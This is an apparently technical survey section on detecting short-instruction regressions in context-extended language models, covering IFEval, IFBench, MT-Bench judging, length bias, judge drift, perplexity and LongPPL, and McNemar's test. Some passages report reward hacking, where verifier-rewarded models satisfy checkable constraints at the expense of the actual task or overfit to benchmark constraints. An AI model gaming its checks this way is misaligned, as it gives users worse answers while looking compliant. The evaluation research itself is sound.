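A program can also pass a poor answer. In one example prompt from Zhou and colleagues, the model must repeat the request word for word and then give a funny name for a time zone. The model repeats the request, gives a name, explains the joke, and then lists several more names. The answer passes because the program checks only the repetition. The scoring for *Jais 2* (2026), a family of Arabic-centred models, partly fixes this by giving zero to any answer that is incoherent, excessively repetitive or in the wrong language, however many explicit rules it satisfies. This is a sensible addition for extended models,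 since a model that repeats one paragraph until it reaches the limit would satisfy "write at least 400 words".

#### Newer sets

Developers know IFEval's 25 types of instruction, and some train their models on them, a problem that has grown with the benchmark's popularity. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test for this. It has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints, such as writing two statements for every question. The requests come from real conversations that were never public, so models can't have trained on them. In 2025 GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 percent on IFBench, while models with only two billion parameters scored above 80 percent on IFEval.

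Overfitting to IFEval can distort a regression test in either direction. If the original chat model was trained on IFEval's constraint types and the extended model's new tuning data omits them, the score may drop sharply even though the broader skill has changed little. If the new tuning data includes them, the score may rise and hide a loss elsewhere. Running IFBench as well makes both mistakes less likely. It also has a multi-turn version, which gives the model a request and an answer and asks it to rewrite the answer to fit a constraint.

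Several test sets from 2026 use longer lists of requirements. *LIFT* (2026) names three: AdvancedIF has 1,645 prompts, typically with 6 to 10 criteria each; ComplexConstraints has 75 public prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each; and MOSAIC has 4,000 prompts with up to 20 constraints each. LIFT's own prompts include scoped constraints, which apply to one part of the answer, whereas IFEval's apply to all of it. *FireBench* (2026) calls IFEval's constraints "surface-level" and instead tests what business software needs, such as a strict output format and a fixed order of items.

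These harder sets are useful when both models score close to 100 on IFEval, because a test that both models pass can't show a loss. But a prompt with 40 criteria is very different from a simple request, such as one for five cat names. A tester who uses only the harder sets could find a regression that doesn't affect typical users, or miss one that does.

### Tests that another model grades

Many instructions, such as "Write a polite apology," have no rule that a program could check, so testers use a judge. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) names MT-Bench and AlpacaEval as examples of this approach, and the two use a judge in different ways.

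MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, so it also tests whether the model can act on a second instruction that refers to its first answer. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the first question, then the follow-up.
2. The judge, usually a version of GPT-4, receives the conversation with grading instructions and gives each answer a grade from 1 to 10.
3. The tester averages the grades.

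In a pairwise test, the judge gets two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. AlpacaEval compares each model with a fixed reference model and reports how often the judge prefers the tested model's answer. To test for regression, a tester can compare the extended model with the original instead. A win rate near 50 percent means the judge has no overall preference. Judges can favour an answer because of its position, so each pair should go to the judge twice, with the order swapped.

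#### The bias towards long answers

Judges often prefer the longer of two answers, even when the extra text adds little. This is a serious problem when testing short instructions, because the failure may be the extra text itself. Suppose an extended model answers "What's the capital of Peru?" with "Lima" and a paragraph of history, while the original answers "Lima". A judge may rate the longer answer as more helpful and so count the regression as a gain.

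Bai and colleagues looked for this bias on LongBench-Chat, their test of 50 questions about long documents, and found no significant preference for length. GPT-4 even marked down excessively long answers. But the judge had a reference answer written by a person and several graded examples for each question, and the test avoided very open questions. With that help, GPT-4's rankings of the answers had a correlation of 0.84 with people's, slightly higher than the 0.82 between people. Without the graded examples, the correlation was 0.79. An open request for an apology has no single right answer to compare with, so the result may not hold for MT-Bench.

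The tester can instruct the judge to mark down answers that include anything the user did not request. They should also report both models' median answer lengths, so that readers can see whether a higher grade came with longer answers.

#### Judge drift

Companies update and retire the models behind their services, so grades from March and September can come from different judges even if the judge's name has not changed. This is called judge drift. In an invented example, the original model scores 5.50 on MT-Bench in March, and the extended model scores 5.20 in September. The tester sends the original's saved answers to the September judge and gets 5.25. The change in the judge accounts for 0.25 of the apparent 0.30 loss.

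To guard against drift, the tester should save every answer, record the exact version of the judge, and grade both models' answers in the same session. The tester can also grade some answers twice to measure how consistent the judge's grades are. Even if the judge is stable, the choice of judge affects the scores. *ComplexIF* (2026) has one part that a program checks and another that a judge grades against a list of criteria, and it analyzes how the choice of judge changes a model's measured performance.

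### Which failures each method catches

| Failure | Program | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Broken format, such as four bullet points where the prompt wants five | Yes, if the prompt sets a rule for it | Sometimes; good content can distract from it |
| Overlong answer | Only if the prompt sets a limit | Unreliable; may get a higher grade |
| Missed stop: the model answers, then carries on | Only if the prompt fixes the length or the ending | Usually, because the text runs on visibly |
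| Summary that nobody requested | Rarely | Only if the grading instructions mention it |
| Rude, wrong or useless answer | No | Usually |

Both methods can miss an unrequested summary. Most IFEval prompts don't forbid one, and the loose rule removes the last line of the answer, where a one-line summary would be. Testers can write their own prompts to catch it, such as "Answer in one sentence and then stop."

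Missed stops are easy to measure without a benchmark, because software that runs language models usually records whether the model ended its answer itself or hit the maximum length. If the original model hits the maximum on 1 percent of short prompts and the extended model on 6 percent, the extended model has a problem with stopping.

Pyatkin and colleagues found a large disagreement between the two methods. They further trained a version of TÜLU 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, rewarding it whenever a program confirmed that an answer met its constraints. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6, while its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The model had learned to put the constraint ahead of the task. For example, if a user asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, such a model will tend to obey the rule even if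 that makes the recipe worse.

They also gave this training to a base model, Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 87.8 on IFEval, higher than the version of TÜLU 3 they started from, so it would look like the better assistant on that test alone. But it scored only 15.3 on GSM8K and 1.1 on AlpacaEval.

### LongAlign: a loss on MT-Bench that the benchmarks missed

Bai and colleagues' LongAlign experiments, from early 2024, are an early example of judge grading on extended models. The tuned copies of ChatGLM3-6B described earlier differed in the long examples that went with their ShareGPT conversations:

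- one had no long examples;
- two had 5,000 and 10,000 examples from LongAlign, in which the language model Claude 2.1 wrote questions and answers about texts from nine kinds of source;
- one had LongAlpaca, an older set of 12,000 examples, of which 9,000 are questions about academic papers and books and 3,000 are short questions.

Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 grade every MT-Bench answer twice and averaged the two grades. They also ran four capability benchmarks: ARC (school science), HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation of a text), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MMLU.

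| Long examples | MT-Bench (1 to 10) | ARC | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.34 | 50.3 | 74.7 | 51.6 | 45.5 |
| 5,000 from LongAlign | 5.51 | 50.3 | 75.1 | 52.5 | 46.6 |
| 10,000 from LongAlign | 5.50 | 50.5 | 74.9 | 52.5 | 45.5 |
| 12,000 from LongAlpaca | 4.93 | 51.5 | 75.4 | 53.2 | 47.1 |

The copy with LongAlpaca data had the best score on all four capability benchmarks and the worst on MT-Bench. It scored 0.7 to 1.6 points higher on each capability benchmark than the copy with no long examples, but 0.41 lower on MT-Bench. A team that checked only the capability benchmarks would have concluded that LongAlpaca was the safest choice for short prompts.

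But the MT-Bench column should be read with care, because the first copy was trained differently from the other three. Those used packing with loss weighting, which makes each example in a packed sequence count equally. Bai and colleagues don't say which method the first copy used.

The training method alone can change the MT-Bench score. Bai and colleagues trained the model on the same 10,000 LongAlign examples in four ways and got these scores:

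| Training method | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| Ordinary batches | 5.61 |
| Batches of similar length | 5.76 |
| Packing | 5.64 |
| Packing with loss weighting | 5.50 |

The 0.16 gain from no long examples to 10,000 is smaller than the spread of 0.26, so it does not show that LongAlign data helps with short instructions. If the copy with no long examples was trained with ordinary batches, it should be compared with the score of 5.61, and the gain grows to 0.27. Either way, there is no sign that LongAlign data makes a model worse at short instructions, at least once its context window has been extended, as every copy's had been.

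The LongAlpaca result is more reliable, because that copy used the same method as the one with 10,000 LongAlign examples and scored 0.57 lower, more than twice the spread between methods. Bai and colleagues think LongAlpaca's narrow range of sources caused the lower score. That is plausible but untested, since the two sets also differ in size and in their short questions. A later section covers whether gaps of this size could arise by chance.

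Bai and colleagues tracked scores during tuning and found that short and long instruction following both improved quickly for about 500 steps and levelled off after about 1,000. A model stopped at step 300 would look worse on short prompts than a fully tuned one, even if extending its context had done no harm. An extended model should therefore be tuned until its scores level off before it is compared with the original.

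### GATEAU: the same long data with fewer short examples

Bai and colleagues always tuned with the full set of ShareGPT conversations. In *GATEAU*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used the same long examples but also tried training with only a tenth of the short ones. They started from Llama-2-7B, with its window extended from 4K to 64K tokens, and ranked the 10,000 LongAlign examples by two measures to find the most useful ones. The first is how much harder it is for the 4K model than for the 64K model to predict the right answer. A large gap suggests that the answer depends on distant text. The second is how poorly the model's attention matches the passages that matter for the answer.

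Si and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade each MT-Bench answer twice. Their scores are on a scale of 100, so 54.3 corresponds to 5.43.

| Long examples | All short examples | A tenth of the short examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 50.5 |
| All 10,000 | 54.3 | 47.7 |
| The top tenth by Si and colleagues' ranking | 58.6 | 53.4 |
| The top half | 57.3 | 54.2 |

Adding all the long examples changed the score by only 0.6 when there were plenty of short examples, but lowered it by 2.8 when there were few. So Bai and colleagues' conclusion that long examples don't hurt performance on short instructions may hold only when there are enough short examples too.

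Selecting which long examples to train on made a bigger difference than leaving them all out. A model trained on all the short examples and the top tenth of the long ones scored 4.3 points higher than one trained on all the short and long examples. Three other selection methods also beat the full set when they kept a tenth of the long examples, with scores of 54.9 to 56.8, so some of the gain may come from training on fewer long examples.

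Si and colleagues also report the two turns of MT-Bench separately for some of their models. The 7B model trained on all the long examples scored 60.0 on first questions and 48.7 on follow-ups. When they cut the short examples to a tenth, the scores fell to 54.5 and 40.9. The drop was larger on follow-ups, where the model has to apply a new instruction to an earlier answer, and an average over both turns would not show this difference.

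These results also show why one paper's scores can't serve as a baseline for another paper's model. Bai and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B models with the same 64K window on the same two datasets, and the models scored between 5.51 and 5.60 on MT-Bench, depending on the training method. Si and colleagues' model scored 5.43. The gap was much larger on LongBench-Chat, which GPT-4 also graded in both papers. Bai and colleagues' models scored between 5.89 and 6.38, and Si and colleagues' model scored 4.88. The cause could be the training settings, the version of GPT-4, or both.

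### IFEval scores before and after extension

Few studies report a separate IFEval score for the same model before and after its context window is extended. The clearest case is *Bootstrap Your Own Context Length*, in which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft extended Meta's finished chat models from 128K to one million tokens. They raised the RoPE base fourfold in each of three stages and trained on 8.3 billion tokens of long synthetic examples, long documents and ordinary short instructions. They then ran five short tests: IFEval, BBH (reasoning puzzles), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU Pro (a harder MMLU) and MuSR (reasoning about short stories).

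| Model | IFEval | BBH | GPQA | MMLU Pro | MuSR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 77.4 | 50.1 | 26.8 | 37.5 | 36.9 | 45.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, extended | 65.9 | 48.7 | 30.4 | 35.3 | 41.5 | 44.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 73.9 | 45.9 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 35.2 | 43.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, extended | 57.0 | 42.4 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 39.5 | 39.0 |

IFEval scores fell by 11.5 points for the larger model and 16.9 for the smaller one, while no other score changed by as much as five points. The five-test average, which the table adds to Wang and colleagues' figures, fell by only 1.4 points for the larger model, so its IFEval loss would have looked like noise if only the average had been reported.

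The table shows a large loss, but it doesn't show that the longer window caused it. Training also replaced some of the behaviors from Meta's own tuning, and short instruction data made up only about 5 percent of the text in the new mix, before weighting. Wang and colleagues suspect the data mix and suggest that a better one, such as TÜLU 3's, could reduce the loss. Li's 2026 experiment with the same 8B model showed that retuning alone can cause a loss this large.

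Wang and colleagues trained a model that was close to a control, a version of the 8B model with the new position settings and only short instruction data, up to 4K tokens. But they report its scores only on a long-context test. Its IFEval score would have shown how much of the drop remained without any long text.

Li's score for the original 8B model was 71.2, and Wang and colleagues' was 77.4, although both used the same 541 prompts. Differences in scoring, decoding or the chat template could each explain part of the gap. The six-point gap is half the loss that Wang and colleagues found, so taking the "before" score from one paper and the "after" score from the other would give a badly wrong answer.

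#### Long-context training without extension

*LoongRL* (2025) reports IFEval scores from before and after training, but the context window stays at 128K. The team used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen2.5 chat models on questions hidden in 16K-token documents, mixing in about 5,000 short maths problems to preserve short-prompt skills. IFEval went from 71.2 to 70.9 for the 7B model and from 81.0 to 78.4 for the 14B model. Some of the 14B model's 2.6-point drop may come from different decoding settings, since the original models answered once at temperature 0, while the trained models' scores are averages over eight answers at temperature 0.6.

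Other models in the same table changed far more. DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, which learned from the long reasoning of a larger model, scored 16.5 points below the original Qwen on IFEval at 7B and 8.4 below at 14B. After reinforcement learning on inputs of up to 60K tokens, QwenLong-L1-32B scored 78.6, up from 72.5 for the R1-Distill model it started from. So training on long inputs doesn't always lower IFEval scores, and training that doesn't extend the context window can lower them a lot.

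#### Studies that report averages or use other tests

In *WildLong*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) included IFEval among five tests with prompts under 1,000 tokens, and they discuss the average of the five. For Mistral-7B, whose original window is 32K, the average fell from 58.2 to 55.0 when they raised the RoPE base, then recovered to 57.4 after tuning on 150,000 long examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose window they did not change, it went from 75.8 to 75.9. These results are only partly reassuring, because an average of five tests can hide a large change in one of them, as Wang and colleagues' 8B model shows.

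*Flora* (2025) has the same limitation. It compares several long-context versions of Llama 3 and QwQ, a reasoning model, with their originals on five short tasks. All the long-context versions did worse, with an average drop of 3 to 4 percent for Flora's own model and at least 8 percent for others of similar size. These averages don't show how much of the drop came from instruction following.

*LongPO* (2025) uses MT-Bench to test short instruction following. It extended Mistral-7B from 32K to 512K tokens in three rounds. In each round, the model answered questions twice, once from a short passage and once from the full document, and was trained to prefer the answer from the short passage. An extra term in the training objective kept its behaviour on long inputs close to the original model's on short ones. The extended model kept its short-task scores, with MMLU going from 59.15 to 59.99,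 while ordinary instruction tuning on the same data caused a clear loss. This is good evidence that the method prevents some damage, but MT-Bench would not necessarily reveal broken word limits or bullet counts, so it can't replace IFEval scores from before and after the extension.

Some studies of short-context ability do not test instruction following. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long Context Alignment with Short Instructions and Synthesized Positions*, trained models for long inputs by skipping position numbers inside short examples. Their short tasks tested knowledge, reasoning, multilingual question answering and coding. *LongForge* (October 2026) warns that long-context tuning may hurt a model on short inputs, but none of the nine benchmarks it uses to check this, from HellaSwag to GSM8K, tests whether a model follows instructions.

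## What perplexity and knowledge benchmarks miss

Most teams that extend a context window report perplexity and a few capability benchmarks, which take little compute and need no judge. Both can stay level or improve while a model gets worse at short instructions.

### What perplexity measures

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text that already exists. The model reads the text from the start and, at each position, gives a probability to the token that really comes next. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ:

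perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

A token's loss is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave the right token. The loss is 0 if P is 1 and 0.69 if P is one half. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a model that gave every right token a probability of one in seven would have a perplexity of 7.

Developers like perplexity because it works on any text and needs no questions, answer key or chat model. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, timed it at 2.8 seconds per document for a seven-billion-parameter model. It also rises sharply when position handling fails, as it did when Chen and colleagues tested a LLaMA model beyond its window. During training, it falls smoothly. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, a 2026 paper on Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, reports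 that perplexity on 64K-token texts dropped by about the same amount each time long-context training doubled.

In 2024, Fang and colleagues pointed to many papers that claimed windows of 32K, 128K or even millions of tokens because perplexity stayed low. Earlier work had warned against relying on this measure. *Giraffe* (2023), a paper on extending Llama models, found that perplexity rises sharply when a text is far too long for the model. Within the range the model could handle, though, perplexity hardly changed while accuracy at finding a line in a long text fell steeply. The two measures also ranked the models in different orders.

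### Ten tokens in a thousand

This can happen with short instructions. Suppose a tester has ten good answers of 100 tokens each. In each answer, the end marker right after the fifth cat name is the one token that decides whether the model follows the instruction. The tester runs the original and the extended model over all 1,000 tokens.

| Tokens | Loss per token, original | Loss per token, extended | Change in total loss |
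|---|---|---|---|
| 10 that decide | 0.100 | 1.600 | +15.0 |
| 990 others | 2.019 | 1.999 | −19.8 |
| All 1,000 | 2.000 | 1.995 | −4.8 |

Perplexity improves slightly after the context window is extended, from 7.39 to 7.35. But the loss on the stop token rises from 0.1 to 1.6, which means the model's probability of stopping in the right place would fall from 0.90 to 0.20.

The gain on each of the other tokens is tiny. A typical token's probability rises from 0.133 to 0.135, and any reduction in loss above 0.0152 on each would cancel the damage. Small gains spread over many tokens are common in real text. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) examined three long-context models that read between 2K and 64K tokens. In almost all settings, doubling the context made more than 40 percent of the tokens easier to predict, and it always made more tokens easier than harder. An extended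 model trained on billions of tokens of books may well improve on books in the same way, by a little on many tokens.

The example also makes perplexity look more sensitive than it usually is, because the ten deciding tokens are in the text. Extension papers usually compute perplexity on books, and a novel contains no instructions like "list five names and nothing else." A model that no longer ended its answers at all could still have the same average. Measuring perplexity also doesn't require the model to write anything. The model gets the correct next token after each prediction, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes.

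Perplexity also mixes how often a model is right with how sure it is, as Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind explain in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. Take a model that answers yes-or-no questions, always gives its chosen answer the probability c, and is right a fraction a of the time. Its average loss is

−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c).

A model that is right 80 percent of the time with c = 0.80 has an average loss of 0.50. One that is right 85 percent of the time with c = 0.99 has an average loss of 0.70, because each of its rare errors adds a large loss. So the less accurate model has the better perplexity. An extended model could therefore get a better perplexity after becoming less accurate, provided it also became less overconfident.

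Veličković and colleagues also prove that if a model can copy some endless string of 0s and 1s with near certainty, then at every sufficiently large length it copies some other string wrongly, even though its average loss on that string is close to zero. They tested this on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, with a row of 0s and the same row ending in a 1. As the rows got longer, the probability the model gave to the final 1 fell sharply, and the perplexities of the two strings drew closer together. The measurements were noisy, but the trend matched the proof.

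### ProLong's perplexity test

Gao and colleagues checked whether they could have used perplexity to choose a good model. They had trained copies of Llama-3-8B with different shares of long documents. For each copy, they computed perplexity on the last 32K tokens of 64K-token books and compared it with scores on six kinds of long-context task, such as answering questions about a book.

Perplexity kept improving as the share of long documents grew, but average task scores peaked at 60 percent long documents and fell significantly when all the data was long. A developer who chose the mix by perplexity would have left out short documents entirely. Scores on the five short benchmarks dropped steadily over the whole range, even as perplexity improved.

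This is probably partly because half of the long documents were books. Training on more books makes a model better at predicting books, whatever happens to its other skills.

A tester could measure perplexity on short text instead, which is closer to the question. Liu and colleagues did this with two small models before and after further training at 32,000 tokens, using WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Here are the results for their models with ordinary RoPE, next to the average accuracy on nine short tasks:

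| Model size | WikiText perplexity | Accuracy on short tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 376 million parameters | 19.9 → 20.4 | 40.1 → 39.6 |
| 776 million parameters | 14.8 → 14.6 | 42.0 → 41.3 |

Both measures got worse for the smaller model, while the larger model's perplexity improved and its accuracy fell. All four changes are small enough to be noise, so they are weak evidence against using short-text perplexity, and a tester can conclude little from a change of 0.2.

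### Perplexity on selected tokens

If the trouble is that a few important tokens vanish in the average, the obvious remedy is to average only those. Fang and colleagues first showed that this works on LongEval, a test in which the model has to find a line in a long list and report the number in it. Most of the expected answer repeats the wording of the question, and only the number depends on the list. They computed perplexity separately for the number and for the rest:

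| Model | Input length | Accuracy (%) | Perplexity, number | Perplexity, rest of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-200K | 2K | 100 | 1.49 | 2.15 |
| Yi-6B-200K | 28K | 48 | 2.08 | 2.24 |
| CLEX-7B-64K | 2K | 82 | 1.31 | 2.22 |
| CLEX-7B-64K | 28K | 24 | 2.59 | 2.24 |

Accuracy collapsed for both models, and the perplexity of the number rose with it. The perplexity of the remaining words barely changed.

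In ordinary text, nobody has marked the important tokens. LongPPL, the measure that Fang and colleagues propose, finds them in three steps:

1. A strong reference model reads a long document and gives each token two probabilities, one based on all the preceding text and one based on only about the last 4,096 tokens.
2. The tester keeps a token if the full text makes it at least 7.4 times as likely (a difference of 2 in log-probability) and if its probability with the full text is above 0.135. The second condition removes tokens that are hard to predict in any case.
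3. The tester computes the perplexity of the model under test on the remaining tokens only.

The reference has to be a separate model, because when each model picked its own tokens, most of them had nearly the same score.

Fang and colleagues tried LongPPL on nine models and 50 government reports, in which fewer than 10 percent of the tokens depended strongly on distant text. They then compared it with three long-context benchmarks. A correlation of −1 would mean that benchmark scores rise in perfect step as perplexity falls:

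| | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

Nine models is a small sample, but the gap is very large, and other teams have adopted the measure. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) used it to predict how much a model gains from more long-context training.

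#### Why LongPPL can't test short prompts

LongPPL can't detect a regression on short prompts, and it wasn't designed to. A 50-token prompt fits entirely within the last 4,096 tokens, so the two probabilities it compares are equal and no token qualifies. Lowering the 4,096-token limit doesn't seem to help much. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compares measures for judging styles of step-by-step reasoning, which are short texts. Ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82, while LongPPL had 0.60 with a 64-token limit and 0.62 with a 256-token limit.

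Better prediction of tokens that depend on distant text does not protect short-prompt skills. Fang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with a method that gives these tokens extra weight, and it beat ordinary training by up to 22 points on LongEval. On six short benchmarks, the models trained with the two methods each averaged 36.9, against 38.6 for the original model.

Qiao and colleagues add a companion measure, ShortPPL, which keeps only the tokens that the reference model predicts better from nearby text than from the full text. It is a useful check on general language skill, but they compute it on 32K-token government reports, so it does not test short requests either.

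The same contrast might work for instructions. A tester could run a reference model over a good answer twice, once with the instruction in the prompt and once without it, and keep the tokens that the instruction makes much more likely. In the example above, these would be the ten deciding tokens, and their perplexity would go from 1.11 to 4.95. The set of prompts would need to yield enough of these tokens, though. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) excludes documents with fewer than ten key tokens from LongPPL because their scores sometimes spike to extreme values. Even a good version of this test would score a given answer, but the test needs to show what the model writes by itself.

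### The case for perplexity

*A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) is the main defence of perplexity. It compared extension methods on the same base models with the same extension data, and concluded that perplexity is still a good general-purpose indicator, even for long tasks. This seems to contradict the near-zero correlations that Fang and colleagues found.

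The difference in set-up probably explains much of it. Fang and colleagues compared finished models from several companies, which cut text into tokens in different ways. A model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so its perplexity per token is higher even if it is just as good. Their figures are consistent with this: the five models built on Mistral or Llama 2 have ordinary perplexities between 3.59 and 4.35, and the four from other families between 4.82 and 5.29. Differences in ordinary perplexity therefore partly reflected which family a model came from.

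A regression test is closer to the set-up of Lu and colleagues, since the original and the extended model share a vocabulary. But ProLong's experiment was also close to that set-up, with every copy starting from the same model, and the wrong mix still had the best perplexity. The LongEval figures also come from one model at a time. Perplexity can probably separate methods that work from methods that fail, but is too blunt for choosing between models that both work reasonably well, which is usually the comparison in a test for regressions on short instructions.

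### How capability benchmarks are scored

Capability benchmarks at least test something users want, but many of them don't let the model write an answer. There are two common ways to score them.

In likelihood scoring, the tester gives the model a question, computes the probability of each answer option as a continuation, and counts the most probable option as the model's answer. When options have several words, some versions divide the log-probability by the length so that shorter options don't have an advantage. In free generation, the model writes its answer, and a program extracts the result and compares it with the correct one.

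Suppose a question offers four planets and asks for the letter of the largest, which is B. These probabilities for the model's first token are invented:

| First token | Original | Extended |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.030 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0.958 |

Likelihood scoring compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters, so both models are marked correct. In free generation, the original model answers "B" nine times in ten, while the extended model nearly always starts with something else, such as "Great question!" It may name Jupiter later in the response, but a user who asked for just the letter would be annoyed.

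A slight loss of reliability shows up first in long answers, because each token is another chance to make a fatal mistake. Suppose a written solution has 200 tokens, each with a 0.1 percent risk of such a mistake. About 82 percent of solutions will be correct. If the risk rises to 0.3 percent, only 55 percent will be. For a one-token answer, the same change lowers accuracy from 99.9 to 99.7 percent. Real models sometimes notice a mistake and correct it, so the true effect is smaller. Multiple-choice tests also hide some of the loss, because models can guess. With four options, a model that forgets the answers to 4 questions in 100 will still guess one of them right, on average, and lose only 3 points.

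ProLong's scores after tuning fit this pattern. Gao and colleagues use a standard testing program, lm-eval-harness, which scores the first four of these benchmarks by likelihood and makes the model write out its solutions to GSM8K:

| Benchmark | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ProLong | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 78.5 | 82.8 | +4.3 |
| MMLU | 67.0 | 64.6 | −2.4 |
| ARC | 60.8 | 64.7 | +3.9 |
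| WinoGrande | 74.2 | 76.2 | +2.0 |
| GSM8K | 68.5 | 58.9 | −9.6 |
| Average | 69.8 | 69.4 | −0.4 |

The average of the four multiple-choice tests rose by about 2 points while GSM8K, which requires written answers, fell by 9.6, so the overall average barely changed. Retuning the original model on the new data showed that most of the GSM8K loss came from that data rather than the longer window, but averaging the scores hides the drop whatever its cause.

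Multiple-choice scores don't always hold up better, and MMLU did fall here. Dong and colleagues also found that losses after extension varied across categories of short task. Treating one kind of score as a stand-in for another can mislead a tester. In the LongAlign experiments, the LongAlpaca copy had the best capability scores of its group and the worst MT-Bench score.

### A parallel from another kind of training

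In 2026, researchers trained several models on another model's answers to general chat prompts, then gave them 200 problems each from IFEval, MMLU and two sets of maths problems. The study didn't extend the context window, but it shows how unevenly such tuning can harm a model's skills.

Most of the models kept roughly their old scores on IFEval and MMLU. Some did much worse on maths problems, especially the harder ones. A tester who ran only MMLU would have missed this drop, because an MMLU answer is a single token and the model doesn't write out any reasoning that could go wrong.

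The researchers think the tuning pushed models into an unfamiliar style of reasoning that they used poorly. The underlying ability seems to have survived, since a small amount of training on the model's own earlier answers to unrelated chat prompts usually restored most of the maths score. Perplexity was a poor guide here too, because how surprising the new training text was to the model only weakly predicted the damage. Lists of three-digit numbers written by another model were more surprising than its chat answers and did much less harm.

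In one variation, a model learned from its own answers, written in the voice of a pirate. Its IFEval score fell, but it lost little or nothing on the other tests, whereas another kind of tuning hurt maths and mostly spared instruction following. With 200 problems per test, a loss of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed in either case.

This matters for extended models because their new instruction data often comes from a different model. ChatGPT, for example, wrote the UltraChat conversations used to tune ProLong. Gao and colleagues suspect that ProLong's GSM8K score fell because Meta had engineered its private tuning data to improve maths. Another possible cause is that ProLong picked up ChatGPT's reasoning style. This can be tested with little compute by briefly tuning the extended model on the original model's own answers to ordinary chat prompts and checking whether the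 score recovers.

### What each measure is good for

Perplexity is a good early check. A tester can measure it on every checkpoint, before any instruction tuning, using a few hundred short texts and some long ones, and the check takes minutes. A sharp rise on the short texts right after the position settings change probably means that something is badly wrong, such as a mistyped scale factor. The tester learns much less if there is no rise.

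Perplexity can also give a false alarm. Qiao and colleagues found that checkpoints from training at a constant learning rate had much higher perplexity, on both LongPPL and ShortPPL, than models whose learning rate had come down by the end of training. Averaging the weights of the last four checkpoints removed most of the gap. A tester who compares a raw checkpoint with a finished original model may therefore see a loss that would disappear once the learning rate came down.

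Capability benchmarks show whether the new training has reduced the model's knowledge or skills. They are worth running after continued pre-training and again after tuning. The set should include at least one test in which the model writes out its answer, and each score should be reported separately. If MMLU and GSM8K both fall, it makes sense to check the short documents in the training mix. If only GSM8K falls, and only after tuning, the instruction data is more likely the cause.

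Neither measure shows whether the model still follows a short instruction. For that, the tester needs IFEval or a judge.

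## Deciding whether a drop is real and whether it matters

Suppose the original model follows its instructions on 433 of IFEval's 541 prompts and the extended model on 417, a drop of 16 prompts, or 3.0 points. Chance could produce a drop of that size, and even a real drop may be too small to matter. To settle this, the tester needs both models' results on each prompt, because the two totals leave out most of the evidence.

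### The original model against itself

A tester can measure chance directly by running the original model twice and counting the flips, which here are the prompts that one run passes and the other fails. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, did this at Amazon with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used greedy decoding (temperature zero), which should in theory give the same answers every time. They also tested a copy with its weights rounded to 4 bits, which really is a different model. These are their IFEval results against the baseline run:

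| What changed | Prompts lost | Prompts gained | Flips, share of 541 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 0.6% |
| One GPU instead of eight | 19 | 17 | 6.7% |
| An older type of GPU | 17 | 17 | 6.3% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 50 | 29 | 14.6% |

The result flipped on about one prompt in fifteen when the GPUs changed, even though the weights stayed the same. Computers round each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the hardware and on which requests run together. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, which affects the rest of the answer.

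Losses and gains nearly cancelled in the harmless runs but not for the 4-bit copy, and that imbalance indicates a regression.

A rerun that changes few outcomes on one benchmark may change many on another. The same plain rerun that flipped 3 IFEval prompts flipped 328 of 5,000 maths problems. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), reruns of several models on reworded school maths problems changed between 1.2 and 2.3 percent of the outcomes. So the tester should rerun the original model on the same prompts as the comparison and the same hardware as the extended model. Extended models may need more GPUs because long inputs take more memory, and changing the number of GPUs alone flipped 36 prompts here.

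### McNemar's test

The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for this kind of comparison in 1947. Prompts that both models pass, or both fail, can't show which model is better, so the test ignores them. If the models are equally good, each flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss. With b prompts lost and c gained, and b larger than c, the chance that fair coins give a split at least this uneven in either direction is

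p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed over k from b to b + c.

C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to choose k flips out of b + c. Researchers usually call a difference significant if p is below 0.05.

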